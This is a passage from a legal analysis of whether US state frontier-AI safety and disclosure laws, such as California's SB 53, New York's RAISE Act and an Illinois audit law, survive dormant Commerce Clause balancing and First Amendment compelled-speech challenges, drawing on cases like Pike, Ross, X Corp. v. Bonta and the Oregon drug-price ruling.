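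The comparison is imperfect because the drug makers sold to national wholesalers, while a lab that posts a public link offers the weights directly to everyone, including New Yorkers. The facts would be much closer to *Ellison* if the lab had licensed the weights to one company in Colorado, and that company had built a product and sold it in New York. Arnold & Porter discuss nearly the same situation, in which a tool reaches a state only through people the developer does not control. They consider an extraterritoriality claim possible but uncertain, since *Ellison* was about prices.

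### Why California stands differently

When California requires Anthropic or OpenAI to write a framework or report an incident, it is mostly regulating people who work at their San Francisco headquarters, even if the computers are in another state. SB 53 therefore does not regulate conduct "wholly outside" the state when it is applied to these two companies. New York and Illinois have to rely mainly on their residents' use of the models. That is a sound basis for requiring a report on a public model, but a doubtful one for requiring regular summaries of how a San Francisco company uses its unreleased models at its own offices.

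California's advantage would shrink if a lab left the state. A developer that moved its head office and research staff to Texas but kept its Californian customers would be an out-of-state company with in-state customers under SB 53, as it already is under the Illinois law. The move would not change how AB 2013 applies to it.

New York and Illinois also face different appeals courts. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld a Vermont law in 2001 that required warning labels on light bulbs containing mercury. Schmitt cites that decision as typical of how lower courts treated laws that served a valid local interest, and it would help New York defend disclosures about models that its residents use. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, where the vaping case is a less favorable precedent. *Ross* may have undermined that precedent, since Proposition 12 also controlled how producers in other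 states made their goods. The Seventh Circuit could clarify how much of its older doctrine survives when it decides the pending drug-price case. Of the three frontier laws, SB 315 is the most vulnerable to an extraterritoriality challenge because it adds an audit to the duties in the other two, has no general scope clause like New York's and applies mainly to companies based elsewhere.

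## Pike balancing: burdens on interstate commerce against local benefits

A developer that offers its model to New Yorkers has little chance of showing that New York is regulating wholly outside its borders. It can still argue that the law burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps New Yorkers. Courts judge that claim by *Pike* balancing. Challengers can bring a *Pike* claim against all four statutes, but such claims seldom succeed.

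### Melons and mudguards

The balancing test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Bruce Church grew unusually good cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and trucked them in bulk to its sheds in Blythe, California, 31 miles away, where it packed them in boxes that carried the name of a California packer. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack the melons before they left the state, which would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The order also put that year's crop, worth $700,000, at risk of rotting. Arizona's only reason for the order was that it wanted the melons to be identified as Arizona-grown.

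In Pike, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that courts should uphold an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." The burden a court will tolerate depends on how important the local interest is and whether the state could serve it as well with less effect on other states. Arizona lost the case, and Stewart said the nature of the burden mattered more than its size. The Court had long distrusted laws that make a company do work in a state when it could do that work more efficiently elsewhere. The frontier laws do not have that defect, since a developer may write its safety framework anywhere.

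An older U.S. Supreme Court case, *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), is closer to AI safety. Illinois required trucks to carry a new curved mudguard, while at least 45 states allowed the ordinary straight flap and Arkansas required it. A trailer crossing both Illinois and Arkansas needed its guards changed on the way. The change took two to four hours and involved welding, which was dangerous if the trailer carried explosives. The rule also disrupted "interlining," in which one trucking company hands a loaded trailer to another. Five of the six companies that sued got more than 60 percent of their business that way. The trial court found that the curved guards were no safer than the old ones and created new hazards, because they overheated the brakes and could fall off on the highway.

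The Supreme Court struck the law down, but Justice William O. Douglas said that the cost of fitting the guards, between $4,500 and $45,840 for each company, would not have been enough on its own. He wrote that safety laws carry a strong presumption of validity and that cases in which a nondiscriminatory one fails are "few in number." He added that a new safety device might be so compelling that the state requiring it need not give way to other states. Illinois could cite that remark to defend its AI audit.

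### How the Court split in *Ross*

The pork producers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) brought a *Pike* claim alongside the extraterritoriality claim that all nine justices rejected. They alleged that Proposition 12 would cost the industry $290 million to $348 million and raise the cost of production by more than $13 a pig, or 9.2 percent. They lost 5–4, but the five justices in the majority did not agree on why. The table uses law professor Brannon Denning's count of the votes, from his paper *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

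| Justices | Can a court weigh these costs against these benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | California wins |
| Barrett | No, because the two sides have no common measure | Yes | California wins |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | California wins |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back to the lower court |

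Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that no court could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. Gorsuch repeated Justice Antonin Scalia's comparison of such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. He added that Congress could override Proposition 12 if it really threatened the industry. Barrett's objection was narrower, since she would balance burdens and benefits that could be measured in the same way.

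The other six justices kept the test. Sotomayor pointed out that courts weigh unlike things against each other in other areas of law. Roberts thought *Pike* protected free trade in a national market, and noted that the Court had used it against nondiscriminatory laws that did not involve transportation.

The producers lost because the six justices who were willing to balance disagreed about whether the burden was substantial. Sotomayor and Kagan joined Gorsuch and Thomas in finding that it was not. They reasoned that farmers could give all their pigs more room, keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there, and that if some left the market, competitors could take their place. Barrett did find a substantial burden but would not weigh it against the law's local benefits.

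Lawyers disagree about what this means. The Congressional Research Service concluded that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will balance burdens against benefits. Denning instead counts a solid majority of justices for *Pike* as an independent test. His reading has better support, because the six justices agreed that courts may balance even when no one alleges a discriminatory purpose, as Howe also reported in *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*.

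The harder obstacle, which defeated the pork producers, is proving a burden on interstate commerce. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts follow the narrowest ground that supports the result. Law professors Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that this is the four-justice opinion, under which the cost of changing a company's preferred way of operating does not count as a burden on commerce. They trace this rule to *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), which let Maryland ban oil producers from running gas stations there. On their reading, an AI developer would have to show something worse than the cost of compliance before a judge considered the law's benefits.

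If a case reached the balancing stage, Justice Barrett might be willing to weigh the burdens against the benefits, because the frontier laws aim partly to prevent $1 billion in property damage, a harm that, unlike cruelty to pigs, is measured in dollars. That comparison could hurt a state whose law turned out to prevent very little.

### Burdens that might still be enough

Arnold & Porter told its industry client that the best candidates for a *Pike* claim after *Ross* are laws with one of these features:

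- A company cannot avoid the law by leaving the state's market.
- A company cannot split its production into compliant and noncompliant lines.
- A company cannot pass the cost on to its customers.
- The cost falls much more heavily on customers in other states than on customers at home.

Roberts's opinion suggests that at least four justices would also count non-financial harm. He worried that group housing might spread disease among pigs, and that farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply anyway, because meat from one animal goes to many states.

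Read literally, SB 53 has the first of these features, because a lab that blocked every Californian user would still need a safety framework. All three frontier laws make it hard to split production, because a developer cannot write a safety framework for only the Illinois part of a model. The last feature helps challengers least, because the Illinois audit is unlikely to raise the price of a chatbot more for a subscriber in Ohio than for one in Chicago.

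### The separate rule against discrimination

A company that can show that a law discriminates against out-of-state businesses does not need *Pike*. Courts generally strike down a law that clearly favors local businesses unless the state proves that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable neutral alternative exists. Under *Pike*, the challenger has the burden of proof instead.

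The only obvious target for a challenge in the four AI statutes is the RAISE Act's exemption for academic research in New York. Few universities train models at the scale these laws cover, and a court could remove the geographic limit without changing companies' duties.

A neutrally worded law can also discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and Gorsuch thinks the main purpose of *Pike* is to detect such discrimination. A rival might argue that California's incumbents wanted SB 53 because new competitors would find it hard to comply. But the law's heaviest duties, and the fines for violating them, fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco, so the legislature was probably not trying to protect local companies.

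### The argument from Andreessen Horowitz

The most developed *Pike* argument against state AI laws comes from Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, wrote for the firm in September 2025, before SB 53 became law and while the RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature. Their case against such laws has three premises:

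1. Most of the compliance costs fall outside the state.
2. The state's own residents gain little.
3. Developers, especially startups, have few ways to avoid or reduce the costs.

If all three hold, the burden looks clearly excessive. They deserve separate answers, because each is partly true.

New York's and Illinois's laws impose most of their costs on companies based elsewhere, while California's imposes a much smaller share on them. But in *Ross*, the producers alleged that most of the cost would initially fall on out-of-state firms, and that allegation did not save their *Pike* claim.

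The burden also differs in kind. Pork producers had to change their barns, while the frontier laws mainly require companies to write and publish a document. A company that already has internal rules for dangerous capabilities can publish a framework without changing its model. This distinction is weaker for the duty to follow the framework, which may require tests the company would otherwise skip, and for the Illinois audit.

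Perault and Ramaswamy reply that paperwork can make products worse by diverting staff from routine safety problems to catastrophic ones. Their argument resembles Roberts's concern about the health of pigs and the truckers' argument in *Bibb*, but the truckers had convincing testimony that the new mudguards created hazards. A developer would need comparable evidence, for example that engineers stopped work on an actual safety problem to write a report.

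The two authors also object that a developer cannot limit its disclosures to the risks in one state. That is correct, but it also means one document can serve several states. New York's wording is the strictest, so a framework that satisfies New York should satisfy California and Illinois with few changes. Once a company has written it, each additional state that adopts the same requirement adds little cost.

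Perault and Ramaswamy argue that safety protocols and audits have no clear link to better safety, and that a malicious developer could complete all the procedures and still release a harmful product. They may be right that such procedures accomplish little. But under *Pike*, courts weigh a law's "putative" benefits, and under *Bibb*, they must uphold a safety law unless its effect is too slight or doubtful to outweigh the national interest in free commerce. The law is presumed valid, so the legislature does not have to prove that it will work. Relying on that presumption alone would be risky for a state, since the mudguard law in *Bibb* had the same presumption and was struck down on the evidence.

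A challenger could add an objection that the a16z essay does not develop. Catastrophic risk is national, but *Pike* counts only local benefits, so a state may be able to claim only its own share of the harm that its law prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Illinois act costs all covered developers together $50 million a year, and that a catastrophe would do $100 billion in damage, spread evenly over the country's population. Illinois has a little under 4 percent of that population, so it would bear about $4 billion of the damage. For the benefit to Illinois alone to justify the total cost, the act would have to reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 1.25 percentage points. If a court counted the whole country's losses, a reduction of 0.05 points would be enough.

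This is the best version of the argument that benefits are small, but it does not defeat the law. Illinois residents would suffer their share of a national disaster, and a state may protect them from it even though people elsewhere benefit too. The law's local benefits also don't have to equal its burdens, because a court can strike it down under Pike only if the burdens are *clearly* excessive. No one can say with confidence how much a safety framework changes the odds of a disaster, and that uncertainty will usually help the state because the challenger has to prove the imbalance.

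Perault and Ramaswamy argue that none of the options open to pork farmers works for AI developers, because users can easily get around a block on access from one state, developers cannot control where others run an open model, and a company that offers its product for free has no price to raise.

The point about open models is strong, because a lab that has published its weights cannot withdraw from New York. The point about prices is much weaker for large frontier developers. A company with more than $500 million in revenue has paying customers, and Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might treat a free product as merely the company's preferred business model.

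They were most concerned about startups, which they call "Little Tech," and warned that the RAISE Act, as it then stood, could stop a small company from releasing a model. Later amendments largely addressed this concern by limiting the framework duty and the penalties to large developers. The concern applies more to AB 2013, which has no revenue threshold.

### Can a developer treat each state differently?

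Much of this dispute depends on whether a company can obey one state's law in that state alone. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in New York struck down the state's ban on sending minors certain sexual material over the internet. She assumed that a website could not shut out the users of any one state, and concluded that the ban affected publishers everywhere. She ruled that the ban was invalid both because it reached into other states and because it failed *Pike*.

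*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that this assumption is out of date because companies can now locate users, switch features on and off, and adapt a service to each state's rules. Its main evidence is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify their visitors' ages, and recognized that the internet had changed greatly since the 1990s. It concludes that a challenger needs concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible or excessively costly, and cannot just object to a patchwork of state laws.

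*Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it supports this conclusion only by analogy. An earlier decision that Goldsmith and Volokh cite supports it more directly. In 2014, the Ninth Circuit rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to a California law requiring captions on online video, because CNN could offer the captions to Californians alone.

The argument works well for a website but less well for a trained model. A developer can show users in Illinois a different warning screen, filter certain answers there or refuse to serve the state. But it cannot easily train a separate model for Illinois, or vary by state the security around a model's weights or the tests it runs before using a model internally. In *Ross*, it mattered a great deal that pork producers could keep a separate herd for California, and AI developers largely lack an equivalent option. They must then follow the state's rule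 across their whole business or leave the state, and on SB 53's literal wording even leaving might not free them from the rule. The Harvard essay goes too far in saying that state AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state.

This would matter most for a law that required changes to the model itself. In April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, which requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI bases its *Pike* claim on the argument that compliance could mean retraining or redesigning its Grok model, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. A challenger to the frontier laws could not easily make that argument, because those laws let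 each developer choose its own safety measures.

Even when a company blocks users in a state, some will evade the block. Goldsmith and Volokh would give states broad freedom to regulate online content, at least if the law includes a defense for companies that make reasonable efforts to keep that content out of the state. A similar defense for AI developers would answer much of a16z's complaint that blocks are easy to evade, though it would help less for a lab that publishes its weights.

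### How large is the burden?

A *Pike* claim needs numbers on the burden, but Perault and Ramaswamy give none for what a frontier law would cost a developer. The largest figure in their essay comes from a legislative analysis of a different California bill, AB 1018, which estimated that the bill could cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They also cite a study that found profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones under Europe's privacy law. That law governs how businesses of almost any size handle personal data, so its effect on profits is a poor guide to the cost of a reporting duty that falls mainly on a few very large companies.

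Suppose, purely for illustration, that a large frontier developer employs 20 people full time on all three frontier laws at $500,000 each. The total of $10 million would be 2 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. The company near the threshold would have to spend $46 million a year to reach 9.2 percent of revenue. The comparison with *Ross* is rough because the producers' 9.2 percent referred to production costs, not revenue. But four justices did not consider even the producers' figures a substantial burden.

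A startup that spends $200,000 on lawyers to describe its training data could more easily show a serious cost relative to its size than a large company could, but it would still have to show a burden on interstate commerce as a whole. Under *Exxon*, the Commerce Clause does not protect particular companies from burdensome rules. If larger rivals in other states took over the startup's customers, a court could conclude that trade had continued with different sellers.

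### Do the states' duties contradict one another?

Challengers often describe state AI laws as a patchwork, which can mean either that the rules differ or that they conflict. Different rules add expense, but conflicting rules are worse because a company that obeys one state's law breaks another's, as the truckers did when they drove from Illinois into Arkansas.

The Supreme Court said in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987) that it had struck down laws subjecting activities to "inconsistent regulations," and some lower courts turned that remark into a separate test. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that the test survived *Ross* and would treat inconsistency as one more burden to weigh under *Pike*. The Congressional Research Service considers the question open because the justices did not decide how to handle laws that impose conflicting requirements. Whether inconsistency is a separate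 test or a burden under *Pike*, a challenger must show that the laws actually conflict.

The deadlines for incident reports do not conflict, because a company that reports within the 72 hours allowed by New York and Illinois also meets California's 15-day deadline. But the stricter states in effect set the national deadline, so the company loses most of the time California allows for investigation and may need to correct an early report later. This burden closely resembles the one in *Ross*, where one state's strict rule shaped production elsewhere.

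The Illinois audit does not conflict with the other laws either. Neither California nor New York requires or forbids an audit, and the auditor checks the company against a framework that the company can use in all three states. The audit is better understood as an additional burden, probably the most expensive of the disclosure duties, and most of its cost falls outside Illinois. Illinois can answer that the audit gives the state a benefit the other two laws do not provide, because it is the only duty that gives the public an outsider's view of whether a company keeps its promises.

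Two states' requirements could directly conflict. One state might require developers to publish the full results of tests for biological-weapons capability while another made publishing them a crime. Or one might require auditors to keep copies of security documents that another barred from leaving the company. The frontier laws reduce this danger by letting developers redact sensitive information. The more states add their own audits, forms and definitions, the closer a challenger will come to having the kind of evidence that succeeded in *Bibb*.

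### The record since *Ross*

The available decisions on *Pike* claims since *Ross* favor the states, though there is no ready tally. In 2025, the First Circuit ruled for Massachusetts on pork sales, rejecting a challenge that producers had brought partly under *Pike*, according to Casemine's *Evenhanded Pork Sales Bans Survive*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) refused to block the state's ban on products containing PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, while cookware makers' dormant Commerce Clause challenge went on.

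Businesses have won dormant Commerce Clause cases in this period, but on grounds other than *Pike* balancing. Two of these cases turned on discrimination. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) held that New York could not give priority for marijuana licenses to applicants with convictions under New York law. In a suit filed two months after *Ross*, out-of-state breweries won an order against a Maryland law that kept them from delivering beer to customers there, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. The drug makers' win over Minnesota in *Ellison* rested on extraterritoriality.

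Some scholars would abandon balancing altogether. Kalen (2026), in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Formant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries*, wants courts to ask only whether a state intended to discriminate. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a different test, whether a law undermines the constitutional conditions for a functioning union, and says this test matters more now that *Ross* has narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause. Private companies can still bring *Pike* claims, although an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the Justice Department may not use the doctrine against nondiscriminatory laws.

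A *Pike* claim may be useful to a developer even if it eventually fails. Arnold & Porter notes that courts rarely struck down laws under *Pike* even before *Ross*, but often let challengers demand documents and testimony from the state. A company could use this discovery to ask what evidence the legislature had that safety frameworks reduce risk. Illinois is the most vulnerable to such questions, because its audit costs more than a published framework and no developer has to complete one until 2028. A state that began collecting evidence from California's incident reports now would be better able to answer.

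## Which mandated disclosures count as commercial speech

A developer with a weak Commerce Clause claim can still argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. The success of that argument usually depends on whether a court classifies the required statement as commercial speech. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that require specific statements, because those laws dictate the content of speech, but they apply the more lenient *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* test to commercial speech.

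The commercial speech label largely explains why the Ninth Circuit split California's climate-disclosure rules in November 2026. The judges treated a company's figures on its own emissions as commercial speech and its figures on its suppliers' and customers' emissions as noncommercial, although the same statute requires both.

### Two definitions and a report nobody reads before buying

The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction," as a price tag does. The definition is harder to apply to speech that mixes advertising with health advice. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983), a contraceptive maker wanted to mail unsolicited pamphlets that promoted its products and also discussed family planning and venereal disease. The Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech because the company conceded that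 they were advertisements, they referred to particular products, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. The Court added that speech can be commercial without having all three of these characteristics, which lawyers call the Bolger factors.

A drug company may have to file an annual report with a state agency explaining why the price of a medicine went up. Almost no patient reads the report before filling a prescription. Under the narrow definition, the report is not commercial speech because it offers nothing for sale. Under the Bolger factors, the answer is unclear. The report refers to a particular product, but it is not an advertisement, and the company writes it only because the law requires it to. A judge who counted factors would probably call it noncommercial, while one who stressed that no factor is decisive could call it commercial.

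The Ninth Circuit has sometimes used a looser definition. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case about social media companies, the court acknowledged some exceptions to the narrow definition, such as safety warnings from cell phone retailers, and explained that such speech "communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction." That wording covers the drug company's price and arguably its reasons. But in an earlier case about profiles on IMDb, the film database, the court found that the profiles proposed no transaction, so it did not reach the Bolger factors.

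The factors also assume that a company chose to speak. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that litigates for business interests, argued in a brief against the climate laws that the compelled reports meet none of the factors and that the laws should therefore face strict scrutiny. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case about drug prices, Judge Lucy Koh drew the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch, reasoning that a test designed for advertising is a poor guide to mandatory reports. Her view is more convincing, since a charity's tax return would also fail most of the factors, and few people would protect it as strongly as a political pamphlet.

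### Reports on children's safety and hate speech

California lost two cases within a month in 2024. In August, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit considered the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. For each service or feature that children were likely to use, the act required an online business to report any risk of "material detriment" to children from how it managed data. The business had to assess possible harms before offering a new one.

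California argued that the First Amendment did not apply at all to a confidential report to the government. The court disagreed, holding that the act forced businesses to give opinions about what might harm children and so made them censors for the state. Because those opinions had no connection to any sale, the court called them noncommercial and applied strict scrutiny. The ruling blocked the reporting duty, which AEI described as a key part of the act. In March 2025 a district judge blocked the rest of the act, and California appealed.

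*X Corp.* concerned AB 587, a 2022 California law for social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, each company had to tell the Attorney General whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. It also had to describe its policies on those categories and report how many posts it had flagged under each. A company that omitted or misstated something material risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

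California's best argument was that AB 587 did not require a company to adopt any definition, so one with no policy on hate speech could say so. The Ninth Circuit replied that this did not change the nature of the speech, because a company would still have to restate its practices in the state's categories and so reveal, for example, whether it considered posts about election fraud to be misinformation. The judges accepted that terms of service might be commercial speech, but thought a company's "opinions about and reasons for" its policies were not. Their choice of strict scrutiny nearly decided the case, because California did not argue that the law could survive it.

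The court also rejected the idea that speech is commercial whenever it might help a customer choose. On that theory, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations, since some users would care. The example is persuasive, so a state cannot defend a disclosure requirement merely by showing that buyers would find the information useful.

In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, Goldman (2024) observed that the judges took a different approach from the Supreme Court, which he thought was increasingly signaling that all compelled corporate speech is commercial. The Ninth Circuit left parts of AB 587 undecided, including the duty to file the text of the terms of service. California settled with X in February 2025 and gave up the provisions the court had found likely unconstitutional.

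### Drug-price reports in Oregon

A year after *X Corp.*, another Ninth Circuit panel upheld Oregon's Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act. The law applies when a drug that costs at least $100 a month rises in price by 10 percent or more in a year. The manufacturer must report its costs, revenue and profit for the drug, the ten highest prices paid abroad and the factors behind the increase. A state regulation calls for a narrative explanation of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors." Oregon posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. By December 2023 manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to their trade association, PhRMA. The state had not published any of them when the court ruled.

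The trial judge considered the reports commercial speech but struck down the requirement under *Central Hudson*. The Ninth Circuit reversed, two to one. In much of her opinion, Koh questioned PhRMA's argument, drawn from *X Corp.*, that courts should presume every mandatory report faces strict scrutiny unless it qualifies as commercial speech. She pointed out that a law requiring price information in every television advertisement would then get lighter scrutiny than one requiring the same information in an annual filing, even though the filing is less burdensome. The tax form on which charities describe their missions and finances would probably face strict scrutiny too.

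She preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for reports that demand a political or ideological statement. She did not adopt that rule because *X Corp.* might conflict with it, and a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier one. Instead, she assumed PhRMA's approach was correct and held that Oregon's reports were still commercial speech, because they gave buyers economic information about particular products on the market and that information had little meaning outside those sales. Hate speech, by contrast, is a subject people argue about whether or not they use a social media platform.

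Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He accepted that Oregon could ask for basic marketing facts, such as current and past prices, but considered a company's pricing strategy noncommercial. He relied on the statement in *X Corp.* that a company's reasons differ in kind from its terms. Koh answered that a manufacturer can list the factors it considered as a matter of historical fact. Oregon helped her argument by telling the judges it would accept a short list: "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return." That concession makes the ruling narrower than the regulation's wording, so a state that insisted on a frank account of a company's thinking could not rely on the ruling as easily.

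The decision may not last. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, PhRMA petitioned the Supreme Court in February 2026, and xAI filed a supporting brief in March, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). On June 22 the justices asked the federal government for its views. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge* (Morgan, 2026) cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75 percent of cases in which it makes that request. It also describes xAI's argument that if Oregon's law is valid, a state can demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker page for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* lists the petition as pending.

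### Emissions and climate risk

The Ninth Circuit's latest decision involves two California laws from 2023. SB 253 covers companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and SB 261 covers those with more than $500 million. The court estimated that SB 253 reaches about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675 (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs include the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026).

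SB 253 sorts emissions into three groups. Scope 1 emissions come from sources that a company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 includes all other emissions from its supply chain and from the use of its products. SB 261 requires a company to report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to it.

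The court's reasoning, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) recounts it, differed for each kind of report:

- **Scope 1 and 2:** The court treated these disclosures as commercial speech, and the requirement probably survives intermediate scrutiny.
- **Scope 3:** The court considered these figures noncommercial because they concern what other companies do. The requirement probably fails strict scrutiny.
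- **Climate risk:** SB 261 asks companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their business. The court saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, so SB 261 also probably fails strict scrutiny.

The trial judge had called all of these reports commercial speech, so the appeals court changed the outcome mainly by dividing them up. Its ruling is preliminary. The case has gone back to the trial court, which must decide whether it can sever the Scope 3 requirement. If it cannot, Morrison Foerster expects an order blocking all of SB 253. Either side can ask for a rehearing by a larger panel. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) told affected companies that the first Scope 1 and 2 reports were still due on November 10, the day after the decision.

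### What other circuits have done

Several appeals courts have been at least as lenient as the Ninth Circuit toward reporting laws, and one has been notably harsher. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) is therefore not quite right that the Ninth Circuit "alone among the courts of appeals" lets the government compel narratives about products under relaxed scrutiny. Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) is not quite right either, because it denies that the circuits disagree.

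In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's objection to a tax form that asked who had paid him in cash, and limited the protection against compelled speech to political or ideological messages. The First Circuit reached a similar result in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), where Maine required middlemen who manage drug benefits for health plans to disclose conflicts of interest to their clients. The controlling opinion called the speech claim "completely without merit" and pointed to thousands of similar rules, including accident reports and tax returns. In *American Target Advertising v. Giani* (2000), the Tenth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to registration and disclosure rules for charity fundraising consultants without relying on the commercial speech category, although asking for donations is fully protected speech.

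The D.C. Circuit has upheld one Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reporting requirement and struck down another. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), it applied a very lenient test to a rule that investment managers report their holdings to the agency. It did not rule on public release of those reports because that challenge was premature. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), it struck down a requirement that some companies state publicly that their products had not been found to be "conflict free," a label for goods whose minerals did not finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels. Judge Sri Srinivasan objected in dissent that this would give the same statement more protection in a yearly report than on a package. Koh borrowed that argument in *Stolfi*.

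In 2022, the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits treated the social media disclosures required by Texas and Florida as commercial speech, in the cases that later reached the Supreme Court as *Moody*. The Ninth Circuit distinguished those rulings in *X Corp.* because the Texas and Florida laws required platforms to disclose how they moderate content in general, without singling out hate speech or any other category. The Supreme Court also vacated both judgments on other grounds, so they are weak support for a state defending a disclosure law.

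New York will defend its AI law in the Second Circuit, where the precedents are mixed. In 2001, that court treated Vermont's mercury label for light bulbs as commercial speech, even though it was meant to keep mercury out of the trash rather than to correct misleading advertising. But in 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law that required social networks to publish a policy on "hateful conduct," holding that the policy was not commercial speech. On appeal in 2025, the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court what the law required. New York has since enacted the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which closely follows AB 587, and X sued over it in June 2025. That suit raises the same question as *X Corp.*, but in courts that are not bound by the Ninth Circuit's answer.

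Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which reads commercial speech broadly when a company speaks voluntarily. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014), the court held that a supermarket's magazine page congratulating Michael Jordan was commercial speech, although the page offered nothing for sale. It was much stricter about compelled speech in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006). Illinois had required stickers marked "18" on sexually explicit video games, and the court applied strict scrutiny because the sticker conveyed a subjective and controversial judgment. The court is therefore more likely to uphold an Illinois law that requires a company to disclose facts than one that requires it to rate its own product.

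### Testing the distinctions

The table compares the six reporting duties that the Ninth Circuit has classified in these cases.

| Required report | What the company must say | Recipient | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to children | What might harm children who use its services | The state, in confidence | Noncommercial |
| Content moderation | Its existing definitions and policies for hate speech and other categories | The state | Noncommercial |
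| Drug prices | Costs, profit and reasons for a price increase | The state, which publishes all but trade secrets | Commercial |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Past emissions from its operations and purchased energy | The state | Commercial |
| Scope 3 emissions | Emissions of suppliers, customers and others | The state | Noncommercial |
| Climate risk | Expected financial risks and its response to them | The public | Noncommercial |

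In principle, a state can more easily require a company to describe an existing policy than to take a position. *NetChoice* fits this rule. *X Corp.* does not, since AB 587 asked only for existing policies and the judges still found an implied opinion in them. *Stolfi* departs from the rule in the opposite direction, because Oregon asked companies for their reasons, which *X Corp.* had treated as different from their terms. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts have even applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to a securities rule that made companies explain why they bought back their own shares. Asking for reasons therefore does not by itself invalidate a law, but it is riskier when the reasons concern something voters argue about.

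**Facts about a product or views on a public dispute.** This distinction explains more of the results. Drug costs are facts about a product, while the meaning of "racism" is a matter of public dispute. Judge Jesus Bernal used similar reasoning when he found that AB 2013's training-data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But many facts about products are also politically contested. The trial judge in the Oregon case thought drug pricing too controversial for *Zauderer*, and Koh answered only that controversy does not make a report noncommercial. Scope 1 emissions fit the distinction even less well, because they are facts about a whole company rather than a product and bear on one of the most divisive subjects in politics, yet the Ninth Circuit classified their disclosure as commercial speech.

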